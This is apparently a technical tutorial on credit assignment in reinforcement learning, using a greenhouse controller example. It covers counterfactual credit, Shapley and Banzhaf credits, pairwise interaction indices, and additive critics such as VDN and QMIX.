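Suppose the greenhouse also has a valve that waters a tray of seedlings. Opening it the first time earns 10, and opening it again earns nothing. The policy opens the valve whenever the tray is dry, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the controller opens the valve now, the return is 10. If it leaves the valve shut for one step, the policy opens it at the next step, and the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The valve's credit is therefore 10 − 9 = 1. Removing the valve would reduce the return to 0, a loss of 10.

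With a discount factor of 0.99, the credit falls to 0.1, but the loss from removal is still 10. When a controller makes decisions more often and its discount factor is closer to 1 to match, credits therefore tend to be smaller for components whose work can be postponed. A small credit may only mean that the agent can easily make up for briefly omitting the component.

The *performance difference lemma* connects the two quantities. It compares an old policy π with any new policy π′:

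V_π′(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E_π′[Adv_π(s₀,a₀) + γ Adv_π(s₁,a₁) + γ² Adv_π(s₂,a₂) + …]

The advantages are those of the old policy, but the new policy determines which states and actions occur. The proof uses the same kind of cancellation as the ordered decomposition. An advantage is the expected reward plus γ times V_π of the next state, minus V_π of the current state. When we add the discounted advantages along a run, each step's γV_π(next state) cancels the next step's −V_π(current state). This leaves the new policy's return minus V_π(s₀).

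To apply this to removal, let the new policy choose a joint action just as the old one would and then delete component i. In any state, its average advantage is minus the average leave-one-out credit of i, which counts as zero whenever the old policy would not have included i anyway. So

loss from removing i = discounted sum of i's average leave-one-out credits, over the states that the agent visits without i.

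In the valve example, the tray stays dry forever, and the agent loses another 1 unit of reward with each further omission. The loss from removal is the discounted sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The formula includes credits from states that the agent reaches only when the valve is gone. With a working valve, the agent faces a dry tray only once, so a log of its credits during normal operation would contain a single 1 followed by zeros, which add up to 1 rather than 10.

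The formula also assumes that the agent chooses everything else as before. If we retrain the agent after the removal, the performance difference lemma still holds, but the new policy may also change other components. For example, a retrained controller might water the tray with a misting system and lose much less than 10.

### The average future and the one that happened

Q also averages over chance events, such as future weather. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that Q answers "what would happen if", whereas a counterfactual answers "what would have happened if".

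They illustrate the problem with Alice, a girl learning football who joins a game with children she has never met. She plays poorly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. A learning method that credits Alice's actions with the win would reinforce her mistakes. Subtracting the chance of winning that she expected beforehand, about one half, still leaves a large positive credit, because she didn't know how good Megan was. Once the game has revealed Megan's skill, we can instead subtract the chance of winning with a teammate that good, which is close to 1, so Alice's credit falls almost to zero.

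Their *counterfactual credit assignment* does this with a value function that takes hindsight information Φ as an extra input:

credit = G − V(s,Φ)

Φ must be independent of the agent's action, given the state. In the greenhouse, Φ could include the night's wind but not the temperature of the plants at dawn, because the fan may have raised it. V(s,Φ) would then rise too and cancel some of the fan's credit. If the independence condition holds, Mesnard and colleagues prove that the credit still gives the correct training update on average and that its mean square is no larger than that of the ordinary G − V(s).

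Suppose that half of all nights are calm and half are windy, and that each joint action earns 3 more than its value in the table on a calm night and 3 less on a windy one. When the controller runs AC, it earns 17 or 11. Subtracting the ordinary V of 7.5 gives a credit of 9.5 or 3.5, depending on the wind. If we know the wind, we can instead subtract 10.5 on calm nights and 4.5 on windy nights, which removes the effect of the wind and leaves the advantage, 6.5, in both cases.

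Other kinds of luck change what a component does. Suppose instead that the fan adds 8 on calm nights, when warm air would otherwise collect under the roof, and nothing on windy nights, when draughts mix the air anyway. Its average effect is still 4. A grower who must set the fan before knowing the wind should use the average. But if the grower asks what the fan contributed last night, the answer is 8 if the night was calm and 0 if it was windy, not 4. Mesnard and colleagues prove that averaging the hindsight values of an action gives its ordinary Q-value, so the two kinds of credit are consistent even though they apply to different questions.

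Some component credits already use this idea. Mesnard and colleagues' existing examples of valid extra information include the other agents' simultaneous actions in COMA and, for an action with several independent dimensions, the settings of the other dimensions. When we compute the fan's policy-averaged credit with the gas heater held on, the gas heater's setting acts as Φ. But if the policy tends to run the two together, the heater's setting carries information about the fan, and the independence condition fails. Their method then needs a correction that weights the baseline by how much Φ changes the probability of the chosen action.

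In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues credit an action for each later reward separately, instead of for the whole return. The action's contribution to a reward is the expected number of times the agent reaches the rewarding outcome after the action, divided by the expected number under its usual policy, minus 1. For example, an action that raises the chance of a one-off reward from 0.4 to 0.6 has a contribution of 0.5.

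The result depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. An earlier method measured how much an action helped the agent reach a particular later state. Meulemans and colleagues show that if every sequence of actions ends in a different state, each action in a sequence was necessary for reaching its final state, so even irrelevant actions appear to have contributed. In the greenhouse, running the fan may not have helped the seedlings survive, but it was necessary for the outcome "the seedlings survived and the fan had run for 40 minutes". Meulemans and colleagues therefore define outcomes by the reward itself or by the object that produced it.

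### Separating skill from luck in a finished run

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* replays a finished run in a simulator. For a chosen set of time steps, the method redraws the agent's actions from a baseline policy and subtracts the new return from the original one. Wherever the replay is in the same state as the original run and takes the same action, it reuses the original next state and reward. Otherwise it draws new ones. Each action's credit is a Shapley average over sets of steps, and the credits sum to the original return minus the return with every action redrawn.

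The paper tests the method on a task called SkillLuck. The first of 100 actions takes the agent to either a skill branch or a luck branch, and the next 98 do nothing. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward whatever the agent does afterwards, so the last action should get no credit there. The paper argues that the first action should get more credit for a success on the skill branch than for choosing the luck branch.

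Under a random policy, the advantage correctly credits the last action but is 0 for both first actions. The agent picks the right last action only half the time, so both branches are worth one half. Of the methods the paper compares, only its own gives more credit to the first action on the skill branch.

We can check this by hand in a smaller version with only the two actions that matter, no discounting, and the coin toss right after the first action. After a success on the skill branch, the return is 1. Redrawing only the first action lowers the average return by 0.25, while redrawing only the last action, or both, lowers it by 0.5. Averaging over the two orders of redrawing gives the first action 0.125 and the last action 0.375. On the luck branch, the last action gets 0. The first gets +0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, which averages to 0.

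The paper's ranking is therefore correct on average. But after a single lucky win, choosing the luck branch gets a credit of 0.25, twice what choosing the skill branch gets after a success. The method has removed luck from the last action's credit, but the first action's credit still includes it. Including it is defensible if the question is whether the choice led to a win this time, but a reader could easily mistake the 0.25 for a sign that the choice was wise.

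In training, several other methods did as well as or better than the new one when the rewards had no added noise. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the new method did better than all ten others, including those of Mesnard and colleagues and of Meulemans and colleagues. It needed at most a quarter as many episodes, although each took twice as many simulated steps because of the replay. The paper attributes the advantage to noise that the original run and its replay share, which cancels when one return is subtracted from the other.

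The rule for reusing events limits that cancellation. Turning off the fan changes the controller's action, so the replay would draw a new wind for the night unless the state included the wind. If each joint action earns 3 more on calm nights and 3 less on windy ones, a calm night with AC earns 17. Without the fan, the same calm night would have earned 13, so the fan added 4. A replay with a new wind earns 10 on average, which would give the fan a credit of 7. The paper's coin example has the same problem. The return is 100 for heads plus 1 for the right action, and the action's stated effect of exactly 1 requires the original and the replay to share the toss.

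The paper's claim that every action with a causal effect gets a nonzero credit is also too strong. The proof depends on the weighted sum being nonzero whenever an action makes a difference in at least one context, but differences with opposite signs can cancel. In the greenhouse, the electric heater changes the value in every context, yet its six ordered credits average to zero.

As with single components, the credit each step gets depends on the reference. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the reference is random behaviour, nearly every step gets similar credit because a mistake at any of them could prevent success. The steps after the door get almost no credit if the reference is instead a policy that already walks towards the goal but ignores walls. Under both references, picking up the key gets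 about as much credit as opening the door, although it earns no immediate reward.

### Effects through later decisions and through the environment

An omission can change the return by altering the environment or by altering what the agent or other agents decide later. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate these two effects in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*.

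Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, treated by a clinician and an AI system. The AI recommends a treatment at each round, and the clinician can override it. In one run the treatment fails. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that it would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82 if, at step 10, the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. To divide this effect, they compare three cases:

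1. Everything happens as it did, and the treatment fails.
2. The clinician's choice at step 10 stays the same, but both decision-makers later act as they would have done after the other choice. The chance of success is 0.374.
3. The clinician makes the other choice, and everything follows from it. The chance of success is 0.82.

The change from the first case to the second, 0.374, is the effect through later decisions. The change from the second to the third, 0.446, is the effect through the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the effect through later decisions between the clinician and the AI. They suggest that the clinician might bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10, because it may be unreasonable to expect a clinician to predict how the AI would respond.

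The order matters in this decomposition too. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the effect through decisions alone and the effect through the environment alone do not generally add up to the total effect. In the valve example, leaving the valve shut for one step has a total effect of −1, but the two orders split it very differently. If we change the later decisions first, the controller opens the valve now and again at the next step, which earns nothing extra. The effect through decisions is then 0 and the effect through the environment is −1. If we change the environment first, the tray stays dry because the controller follows its original later actions and never waters it. The effect through the environment is then −10, and the effect through decisions is +9 because the controller's reaction recovers most of the loss.

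An action's effects through separate agents also don't sum to its joint effect through all of them. In 600 failed runs of a sepsis simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The effect through the clinician alone plus the effect through the AI alone differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%. Shapley values divide the joint effect into shares that sum to it by construction. The clinician's share fell as the clinician became less likely to override the AI, and it was zero when the clinician never overrode it.

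All these accounts of a finished run depend on what would have stayed the same if the agent had acted differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that several causal models can fit the same observations perfectly and still give different counterfactuals. For example, records of greenhouse nights cannot show whether last night's wind would have been the same with the fan off, because nobody can observe the same night with the fan both on and off. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* redraws chance events whenever the action changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead assume a particular kind of regularity in how unobserved noise produces each outcome. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice, and suggest reporting a range of possible effects when the data cannot determine a single one.

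## Can one number per component describe an action whose parts interact?

The fan is worth 4 when the gas heater is on and nothing when no other device is running, so any single credit for it misstates its effect in at least one of these contexts. That may not matter if the error is small or if someone only wants an average. We can see how much a single number leaves out by separating what the devices are worth alone from what they are worth together.

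### Redundancy and synergy

Let A equal 1 when the gas heater is on and 0 when it is off, and treat B and C in the same way. The whole value table then fits on one line:

Q = 10A + 9B + 0C − 11AB + 4AC − 1BC

The first three coefficients are the values of the devices alone. The coefficient of a pair is its value minus the values of its members, so the two heaters get 8 − 10 − 9 = −11. The coefficient for all three devices would be the value of ABC, which is 11, minus all the other coefficients. This difference is zero, so the formula has no such term.

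Every table of values for components that are either in or out has exactly one formula of this kind. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal call the coefficients *dividends* in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. The term comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players share what they earn together. A formula for n components can need as many coefficients as the table has entries, so it is shorter than the table only when many coefficients are zero.

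A positive pair coefficient indicates *synergy*, meaning the two components are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A negative one indicates *redundancy* or interference. In the greenhouse, the gas heater and the fan have a synergy of 4. Each raises the other's include-exclude difference by 4, so the values provide no basis for crediting the increase to one device rather than the other.

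Components can be redundant without doing any harm. *CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model that writes five search queries at once to find advertisements. The system merges the results and returns one reward for the whole set. In a simplified example, there is room for only one advertisement, and two queries find advertisements worth 10 and 9. The system shows the better one, so the queries are worth 10 together and their interaction is 10 − 10 − 9 = −9. The greenhouse heaters are also worth 10 and 9 alone, but their interaction is −11. They are redundant and also interfere with each other, since running both is worth 2 less than running the gas heater alone.

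### Why fixed numbers fail

Suppose we want to give each device one fixed number, so that the numbers of the devices that are on always add up to the value of the joint action. Ben-Gal and Tong call this requirement *totality* and prove that such numbers exist only if the components never interact.

The proof begins with the joint actions that contain a single device. Running the gas heater alone is worth 10, so its number must be 10. Likewise, the electric heater's number must be 9 and the fan's 0. Both heaters together would then be worth 19, but their actual value is 8. In general, totality requires the value of every group to equal the sum of its members' separate values. Each component then adds the same amount whichever others are present, so the components don't interact.

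Conversely, if no two components interact, the value of every group is the sum of its members' values. For any two components i and j in a group, the group's value is its value without i, plus its value without j, minus its value with both removed. This gives the value of each larger group from the values of smaller ones, so the result follows by working up from single components.

The theorem leaves no loophole, but totality is a demanding requirement because three numbers must reproduce seven values. Credits that only have to add up to the value of the action the agent took are easy to find, since there are many ways to split 14 between the gas heater and the fan. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that the theorem does not rule out using one number per component as a training signal. A Shapley credit averages many contributions, and if each of them gives the correct policy gradient on average,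 so does the Shapley credit.

### Contributions that depend on the context

Ben-Gal and Tong then allow a component's contribution to depend on which others are already present. They require the contributions to add up to the group's value when we build the group one component at a time, in any order. Only the include-exclude differences meet this requirement.

To see why, suppose we add the gas heater and then the fan. The two contributions must add up to 14. If we stop after the gas heater, its contribution must be 10. The first step is the same in both cases, so the fan's contribution after the gas heater must be 14 − 10 = 4. The same subtraction gives the contribution of any component in any context. These differences add up to the required total in every order because the intermediate values cancel, as they did when we divided the advantage by revealing the settings one at a time.

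The greenhouse has twelve of these contributions:

| Device | Nothing else on | One other device on | Both others on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas heater (A) | 10 | −1 with B, 14 with C | 3 |
| Electric heater (B) | 9 | −2 with A, 8 with C | −3 |
| Fan (C) | 0 | 4 with A, −1 with B | 3 |

The contributions are unique only once we have chosen a reference for the missing components, which Ben-Gal and Tong treat as a modelling choice.

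The list also grows quickly, since n components have n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ contributions, or more than ten million for 20 components. The full list describes the values faithfully because it leaves nothing out, but that also means it doesn't simplify them.

An agent choosing what to add next needs to know only what each option would contribute in its present context. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) applies this to choosing which records of past events a language-model agent should see before it acts, within a limit on text length. The method restarts a simulated task from the same state with and without one record, while varying the number of other records from none to nearly as many as will fit. It then trains a small model to predict the difference from a description of the record and of those already selected. After each selection, the model scores the remaining records again, so a record that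 repeats known information can lose its credit. *MemCredit* uses this conditional credit instead of a Shapley average because the goal is to measure what a record would add to the current selection.

### What the rules report about the chosen action

Suppose the controller runs the gas heater and the fan (AC). The leave-one-out credits are again 14 for the gas heater and 4 for the fan. They sum to 18 for an action worth 14, because each credit includes the full synergy of 4. The electric heater is off, and turning it on would change the value by 11 − 14 = −3.

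These numbers correctly describe what would happen if we changed one device. They don't divide the total into shares, and for redundant components they can hide most of the joint effect. When both heaters are on without the fan, the leave-one-out credits are −1 and −2, although the pair yields 8. Guo and colleagues describe two records that contain the same necessary fact. Removing either one alone may have no effect, so both get a credit of zero, but removing both would leave the agent without the fact.

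Shapley credit produces shares that add up. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games between players, and the players here are the components. The credit of component i is

Shapleyᵢ = Σ [|K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n!] Δᵢ(K),

where the sum runs over every context K that does not contain i, and |K| is the number of components in it. The fraction in brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in K come before i. Cheng and colleagues show that this gives the same total weight to each size of context. For the gas heater, we can therefore average its contributions with zero, one and two other devices on, and then average the three results:

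(10 + 6.5 + 3) ÷ 3 = 6.5

The electric heater gets (9 + 3 − 3) ÷ 3 = 3, and the fan gets (0 + 1.5 + 3) ÷ 3 = 1.5, so the electric heater, which the controller left off, ranks above the fan, which it switched on. The calculation is correct, but the three credits sum to 11, the value of running everything, so they divide the value of an action that the controller did not take.

We can divide the 14 that the controller actually earned by calculating Shapley credits over only the two chosen devices. The gas heater gets (10 + 14) ÷ 2 = 12 and the fan gets (0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2. These credits rank the two devices sensibly, but we can't use them to judge whether leaving out the electric heater was right.

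### Where the Shapley formula comes from

The appeal of Shapley credit is that four conditions, or *axioms*, allow no other formula:

- **Efficiency:** the credits sum to the value of all the components together minus the value of none.
- **Symmetry:** two components that make the same difference in every context get the same credit.
- **Dummy:** a component that never makes a difference gets zero.
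- **Linearity:** if the value is a weighted sum of two other values, such as plant health and fuel cost, the credits are the same weighted sum of the credits for each.

The formula for Q shows how these conditions determine the credits. Linearity lets us divide each term separately and add the results. The fan doesn't affect the term −11AB, so it gets no share of that term. The two heaters affect the term in the same way, so they get equal shares. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to −11, so each heater gets −5.5. Dividing the other terms in the same way gives the gas heater 10 − 5.5 + 2 = 6.5, as before.

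Shapley credit therefore splits every interaction equally among the components involved. An equal split is reasonable for dividing a payment when nobody has a prior claim. It is less obviously right when a greenhouse always has its gas heater on and the grower wants to know whether the fan is worth running. The fan's full difference of 4 is then more useful than a share of 2.

Banzhaf credit gives up efficiency and weights every context equally:

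Banzhafᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ Δᵢ(K)

Banzhaf credit began as a measure of the power of players in a game. With five components, a given component has one empty context, four contexts with one other component, six with two, four with three and one with four. Banzhaf credit weights all 16 contexts equally, so those with two other components get 6/16 of the weight. They get 1/5 under Shapley credit, which weights the five context sizes equally. The two rules can differ only when three or more components interact at once, which doesn't happen in the greenhouse, so they agree there.

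Shapley and Banzhaf credit differ, for example, when an agent controls three taps along one pipe and receives a reward of 12 if all are open and nothing otherwise. Shapley credit gives each tap 4. Banzhaf credit averages the effect of opening a tap over the four possible settings of the other two. Opening it adds 12 only when both others are open, so each tap gets 12 ÷ 4 = 3, and the three credits sum to 9 rather than 12.

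Now suppose the designer connects two of the taps to a single switch, leaving two components. Both rules give 6 to each component. The two connected taps keep the same total Banzhaf credit, 3 + 3 = 6, but their total Shapley credit falls from 4 + 4 = 8 to 6, although the pipe works exactly as before. Shapley credits can therefore depend on how the designer divides the action into components. Merging two components doesn't change their combined Banzhaf credit, but Banzhaf credits may not add up to the total.

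The rules give these answers for the greenhouse when the controller runs AC:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | What each device is worth by itself |
| Leave-one-out | 14 | not chosen | 4 | 18 | What the controller would lose by switching off one device now |
| Shapley, chosen devices | 12 | not chosen | 2 | 14 | How to divide the value of AC, averaging over both orders |
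| Shapley, all devices | 6.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 11 | How to divide the value of running everything |
| Banzhaf, all devices | 6.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 11 | What each device adds on average if all contexts are equally likely |

The gas heater comes first in every row, so a grower who only wants to know which device matters most can use any of them. But its credit varies by a factor of more than two across the rows, and whether the fan ranks above the electric heater also depends on the row.

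### An action can pass every single-change test and still be poor

Suppose instead that the controller runs the electric heater alone, which is worth 9. Switching it off lowers the value to 0, and adding either the gas heater or the fan lowers it to 8. Each change on its own makes things worse, but running the gas heater and the fan is worth 14.

Policy-averaged credits don't reveal the problem either. If the policy switches each device on with probability one half, the credits are half of these differences: 4.5 for having the electric heater on, 0.5 for leaving the gas heater off and 0.5 for leaving the fan off. All three are positive, so an engineer checking the controller one component at a time would find nothing to correct.

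Changing two devices at once would reveal the problem. Replacing the electric heater with the gas heater raises the value to 10, and switching on the fan then raises it to 14. But checking pairs may still miss improvements that need three or more changes at once. With 20 components there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs, compared with more than a million joint actions.

Building an action one component at a time has the same weakness. If we start from nothing in the greenhouse and always add the device that helps most, we choose the gas heater and then the fan, and stop at the best action. But if the electric heater alone were worth 11 instead of 9, and the other values stayed the same, we would choose it first and stop there, because adding either of the other devices would lower the value to 8. Guo and colleagues select records in roughly this way, but also consider each record's length.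 They acknowledge that their method may miss records that are useful only together and does not guarantee the best selection.

When components do not interact, changing one at a time is enough to find the best action. Each component has the same effect whichever others are included, so the best action includes exactly those with positive effects. When components interact, a positive leave-one-out credit means that a component helps the action it is in, but the action as a whole may still be a poor choice.

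### Why testing both extremes is not enough

Cheng and colleagues prove that measuring each component alone and in the context of all the others does not generally determine the Shapley credits when there are four or more components, even if we also know the value of the full set. Interpolating between the two measurements might be a way to estimate the credits with less computation, but it won't generally give their exact values.

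The proof changes a value that none of these measurements includes. With at least four components, we can choose a group T that has at least two members and lacks at least two components. T is then neither a single component, nor the full set with one component missing, nor the full set itself. If we change the value of T by δ and leave every other value alone, all the measurements stay the same. But the Shapley credit of each component in T changes by

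[(|T| − 1)! (m − |T|)! / m!] × δ,

where m is the number of components. The same measurements are therefore compatible with different credits.

For example, suppose we add a humidifier to the greenhouse as a fourth device, and discover that the gas heater and the fan together are worth 12 more than we thought, while all the other values were correct. The fraction is 1! × 2! ÷ 4! = 1/12, so the gas heater and the fan each gain 1. The electric heater and the humidifier each lose 1, because adding either of them to that pair now helps less. The measurements at the two extremes would not have shown any of these changes.

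The proof does not apply to three components because the single components, the pairs and the full set make up the whole table. With five components, the single components, the groups missing one component and the full set cover 11 of the 31 non-empty groups, and with ten they cover 21 of 1,023.

Cheng and colleagues score all 31 groups of their five queries. This is practical because they run each search once, save the results, and merge them in different combinations. Leave-one-out credit would need only six scores. For larger sets, we can estimate Shapley credits from a random sample of orders. If the values are additive, every rule gives the same credits and the extra scores are unnecessary. Whether they are worth computing therefore depends on how much the components interact. Cheng and colleagues found a nonzero interaction in about 72% of the pairs of queries they measured.

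### Credits for pairs

Another option is to keep one number for each component and add one for each pair. In a context K that contains neither i nor j, the interaction of the pair is

Δᵢⱼ(K) = Q(K with both) − Q(K with i) − Q(K with j) + Q(K).

The interaction between the gas heater and the fan is 14 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 4 when the electric heater is off, and 11 − 8 − 8 + 9 = 4 when it is on. The values are equal because the greenhouse has no three-way term. In general, the interaction varies with the context, and an *interaction index* averages it over contexts into a single number.

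Guillermo Owen proposed an index for pairs that gives equal total weight to each size of context, as Shapley credit does. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) gave axioms for extending Shapley and Banzhaf credits to groups of any size. One of these axioms is recursive. According to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), it takes one member of a group and defines the group's interaction as the interaction of the other members when that member is present, minus their interaction when that member is absent.

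We can check this in the greenhouse. If the gas heater is always on, the fan adds 4 without the electric heater and 3 with it, so its Shapley credit is 3.5. If there is no gas heater, the fan adds 0 without the electric heater and −1 with it, so its credit is −0.5. The difference is 4, which equals the interaction between the fan and the gas heater.

From these pair numbers, but not from the single credits, the grower can learn that the two heaters should not run together (−11) and that the fan works well with the gas heater (+4). But we cannot add the pair numbers to the single Shapley credits, because those credits (6.5, 3 and 1.5) already sum to the full 11, and adding the pair numbers reduces the total to 3.

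Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, wanted numbers for single components and pairs that add up to the total. But the four Shapley axioms, extended to pairs, no longer determine a unique answer. In the example of the three taps, symmetry gives each tap the same number x and each pair the same number y. Efficiency requires 3x + 3y = 12, so x + y = 4. The other axioms do not determine how to divide the 4 between x and y.

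Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the *Shapley-Taylor index*, which gives 0 to each tap and 4 to each pair. Tsai and colleagues instead choose the numbers whose sums come closest to the values of all the groups under a particular weighting, while matching the empty and full sets exactly. Their *Faith-Shap* index gives −2 to each tap and 6 to each pair. Both answers total 12, but neither describes the pipe exactly. Opening only one or two taps is worth 0, whereas Shapley-Taylor implies 0 for one tap and 4 for two, and Faith-Shap implies −2 and 2. An exact description would also need a number for the group of three.

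The indices can even disagree about whether two components help or hinder each other. Tsai and colleagues give the example of eleven people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1, but every pair costs 0.1 because its members may not cooperate. The indices are:

| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

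The interaction between two people is 1.9 when nobody else is present, since neither could do the task alone. It is −1.1 when one other person is present and −0.1 when two or more are. The Shapley interaction index gives each group size equal weight, so the positive and negative values cancel exactly. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small groups, so the 1.9 dominates. Tsai and colleagues prefer the Faith-Shap answer because it is close to the −0.1 that applies in most groups. That is a good reason if groups are usually large, but a negative interaction would badly mislead somebody deciding whether to send one person or two.

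Pair numbers also take more computation and are harder to read. There are 190 pairs for 20 components and 4,950 for 100. Calculating their numbers exactly generally requires the value of every group of components. Tsai and colleagues compared how many evaluations are needed to estimate them instead. They explained a language model's judgements of film reviews, treating each of 15 words as a component, so an exact calculation would use all 32,768 groups of words. For the same accuracy, Faith-Shap needed about 890 evaluations, Shapley-Taylor about 2,800 and the Shapley interaction index about 4,000. Their estimate for Faith-Shap also used a penalty that favours small coefficients, so some of the reduction may come from the estimation method rather than the index.

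In one review, which said that the writer had "never forgot" a film, both words had negative credits on their own, but their interaction was strongly positive, at 0.818. Showing only the single-word credits would have made the phrase look like criticism.

### What a single number can still do

The best argument for one number per component is that a summary can be useful without reproducing every value. Shapley credits are the closest additive fit to the value table under the weighting that Tsai and colleagues use, again with an exact match for the empty and full sets. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) describes Banzhaf credits as the solution to a similar problem, which in its standard form weights every group equally. We can also use the error of either fit to measure how much the summary leaves out.

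For the greenhouse, the best additive fit with equal weights is

Q ≈ 2 + 6.5A + 3B + 1.5C.

The additive part accounts for about 61% of the variation among the eight values, and the pair terms account for the other 39%. Showing this percentage with the credits would help users judge how far to trust an additive description. If the figure were 99%, few people would need the pair terms.

A fit can be good overall and still pick the wrong action. All three coefficients are positive, so someone who used them to choose an action would switch on everything and get 11, when AC would give 14. The fit ranks AC third, behind ABC and AB. Leave-one-out credits would correctly identify the electric heater as the device to switch off, because with everything on they are 3 for the gas heater, −3 for the electric heater and 3 for the fan.

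An average over contexts is the right number for some decisions. Suppose the grower must decide which device to repair first, and each of the others will be on half the time, independently. A working gas heater would then add 6.5 on average, a working electric heater 3 and a working fan 1.5. These averages are the Banzhaf credits, and they suit this decision better than leave-one-out credits from a single night. But if the controller nearly always runs the fan with the gas heater, they give too much weight to contexts that rarely occur. The grower should then weight each contribution by how often its context occurs, which would bring the fan's average close to 4.

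A display could also show the range of contributions next to the average. The electric heater's credit of 3 would appear with a range from −3 to 9, and the fan's credit of 1.5 with a range from −1 to 4. If the controller is already running AC, the electric heater contributes −3, the bottom of its range, even though its average is twice the fan's.

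## What if the agent's own value function ignores interactions?

Most of the greenhouse credits so far came from the true action values. A real controller would have to get them from its critic, and many critics can't represent interactions at all. Their designers build them as a sum with one term per component:

Q̂(s,a) = q₁(s,a₁) + q₂(s,a₂) + … + qₙ(s,aₙ)

An *additive* critic is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the state and the setting of a single component. With such a critic, the electric heater has the same credit whether the gas heater is on or off.

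### Why designers use a sum

Each extra on/off component doubles the number of joint actions. For 20 devices, a network with one output per joint action would need over a million outputs, whereas an additive critic needs only 40, two for each device.

A sum also makes it easy to find the best joint action, because the agent can choose the best setting of each component separately. This helps during training too, since Q-learning, a common method, uses the value of the best next action in every update. An additive critic also learns more from the same data, because every night with the fan on helps train the fan's term, whatever else was running. The critic can therefore estimate the value of combinations that nobody has tried.

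Ji He and colleagues used such a sum for their Reddit agent in 2016. One version of the agent used a critic that estimated a value for including each comment, and it picked the comments with the highest values. Another version used a critic that processed the chosen comments together, so it could represent redundancy. On a science forum, the two versions had average popularity scores of 570 and 573 when picking two comments. With five comments, the agent scored 942 with the additive critic and 981 with the other, perhaps because larger sets contain more repetition.

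In one example, two comments each explained that white dwarf stars will cool into black dwarfs. The additive critic predicted that adding the second comment to the first would raise the value by 86%, while the other critic predicted 26%. The lower figure is more plausible, but the paper doesn't give the second comment's real effect.

He, Ostendorf and He (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge and Two-Stage Q-functions*, used the additive critic to shortlist joint actions quickly and the other critic to choose from the shortlist. This works only if the shortlist includes the best action. In the greenhouse, the best additive fit ranks the gas heater with the fan (AC) third, so the shortlist would need at least three actions to include it.

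Researchers working on teams of agents adopted similar critics. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) describes two well-known ones. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) add up one value per agent. QMIX combines these values with a learned *monotone* function, which never decreases when one of them increases. Under either method, if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, their joint action maximises the critic's estimate for the team.

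Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, applied additive critics to offline learning, in which an agent learns from existing records and can't try anything new. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) also uses an additive critic, because patient records contain too little data on the 1,870 possible combinations of ventilator settings.

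Some critics, such as the one in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026), average the terms instead of adding them. This doesn't change which action looks best, but it can mislead anyone who reads credits directly from the terms. If a critic averages three terms and one of them rises by 9 when the electric heater turns on, the critic's estimate rises by only 3.

### The wrong sign for the electric heater

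Suppose the greenhouse controller has tried all eight combinations equally often, and its critic has learned the best additive fit, 2 + 6.5A + 3B + 1.5C. The table compares the critic's estimates with the true values. The last column gives the best fit for a critic that can use any monotone function.

| Joint action | True value | Additive critic | Monotone critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
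| A | 10 | 8.5 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 8.5 |
| C | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| AB | 8 | 11.5 | 9 |
| AC | 14 | 10 | 12.5 |
| BC | 8 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| ABC | 11 | 13 | 12.5 |

As before, the additive fit accounts for about 61% of the variation. It gives running everything the highest value, so a controller that follows it gets 11 instead of the 14 it would get from AC.

The critic's credit for the electric heater is 13 − 10 = +3. This credit is exactly faithful to the critic and explains the choice, because the controller switched the heater on to gain those 3 units of estimated value. But the heater's real effect alongside the gas heater and the fan is 11 − 14 = −3.

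Trying a different credit rule won't reveal the mistake. Leave-one-out, singleton and Shapley credit all give +3, because an additive critic assigns the heater the same contribution in every context. The three rules agree for any additive critic, even an inaccurate one, but an engineer who computed all three might take their agreement as confirmation that the credit is right.

The credit also depends on which combinations are in the critic's training data. Suppose the data came only from nights when the gas heater was on, with the four combinations that include it equally common. The best additive fit would then give the electric heater a credit of −2.5, the average of its real effects without the fan (−2) and with it (−3). The credit would change sign even though the greenhouse and the form of the critic are the same as before, and the controller would correctly choose AC.

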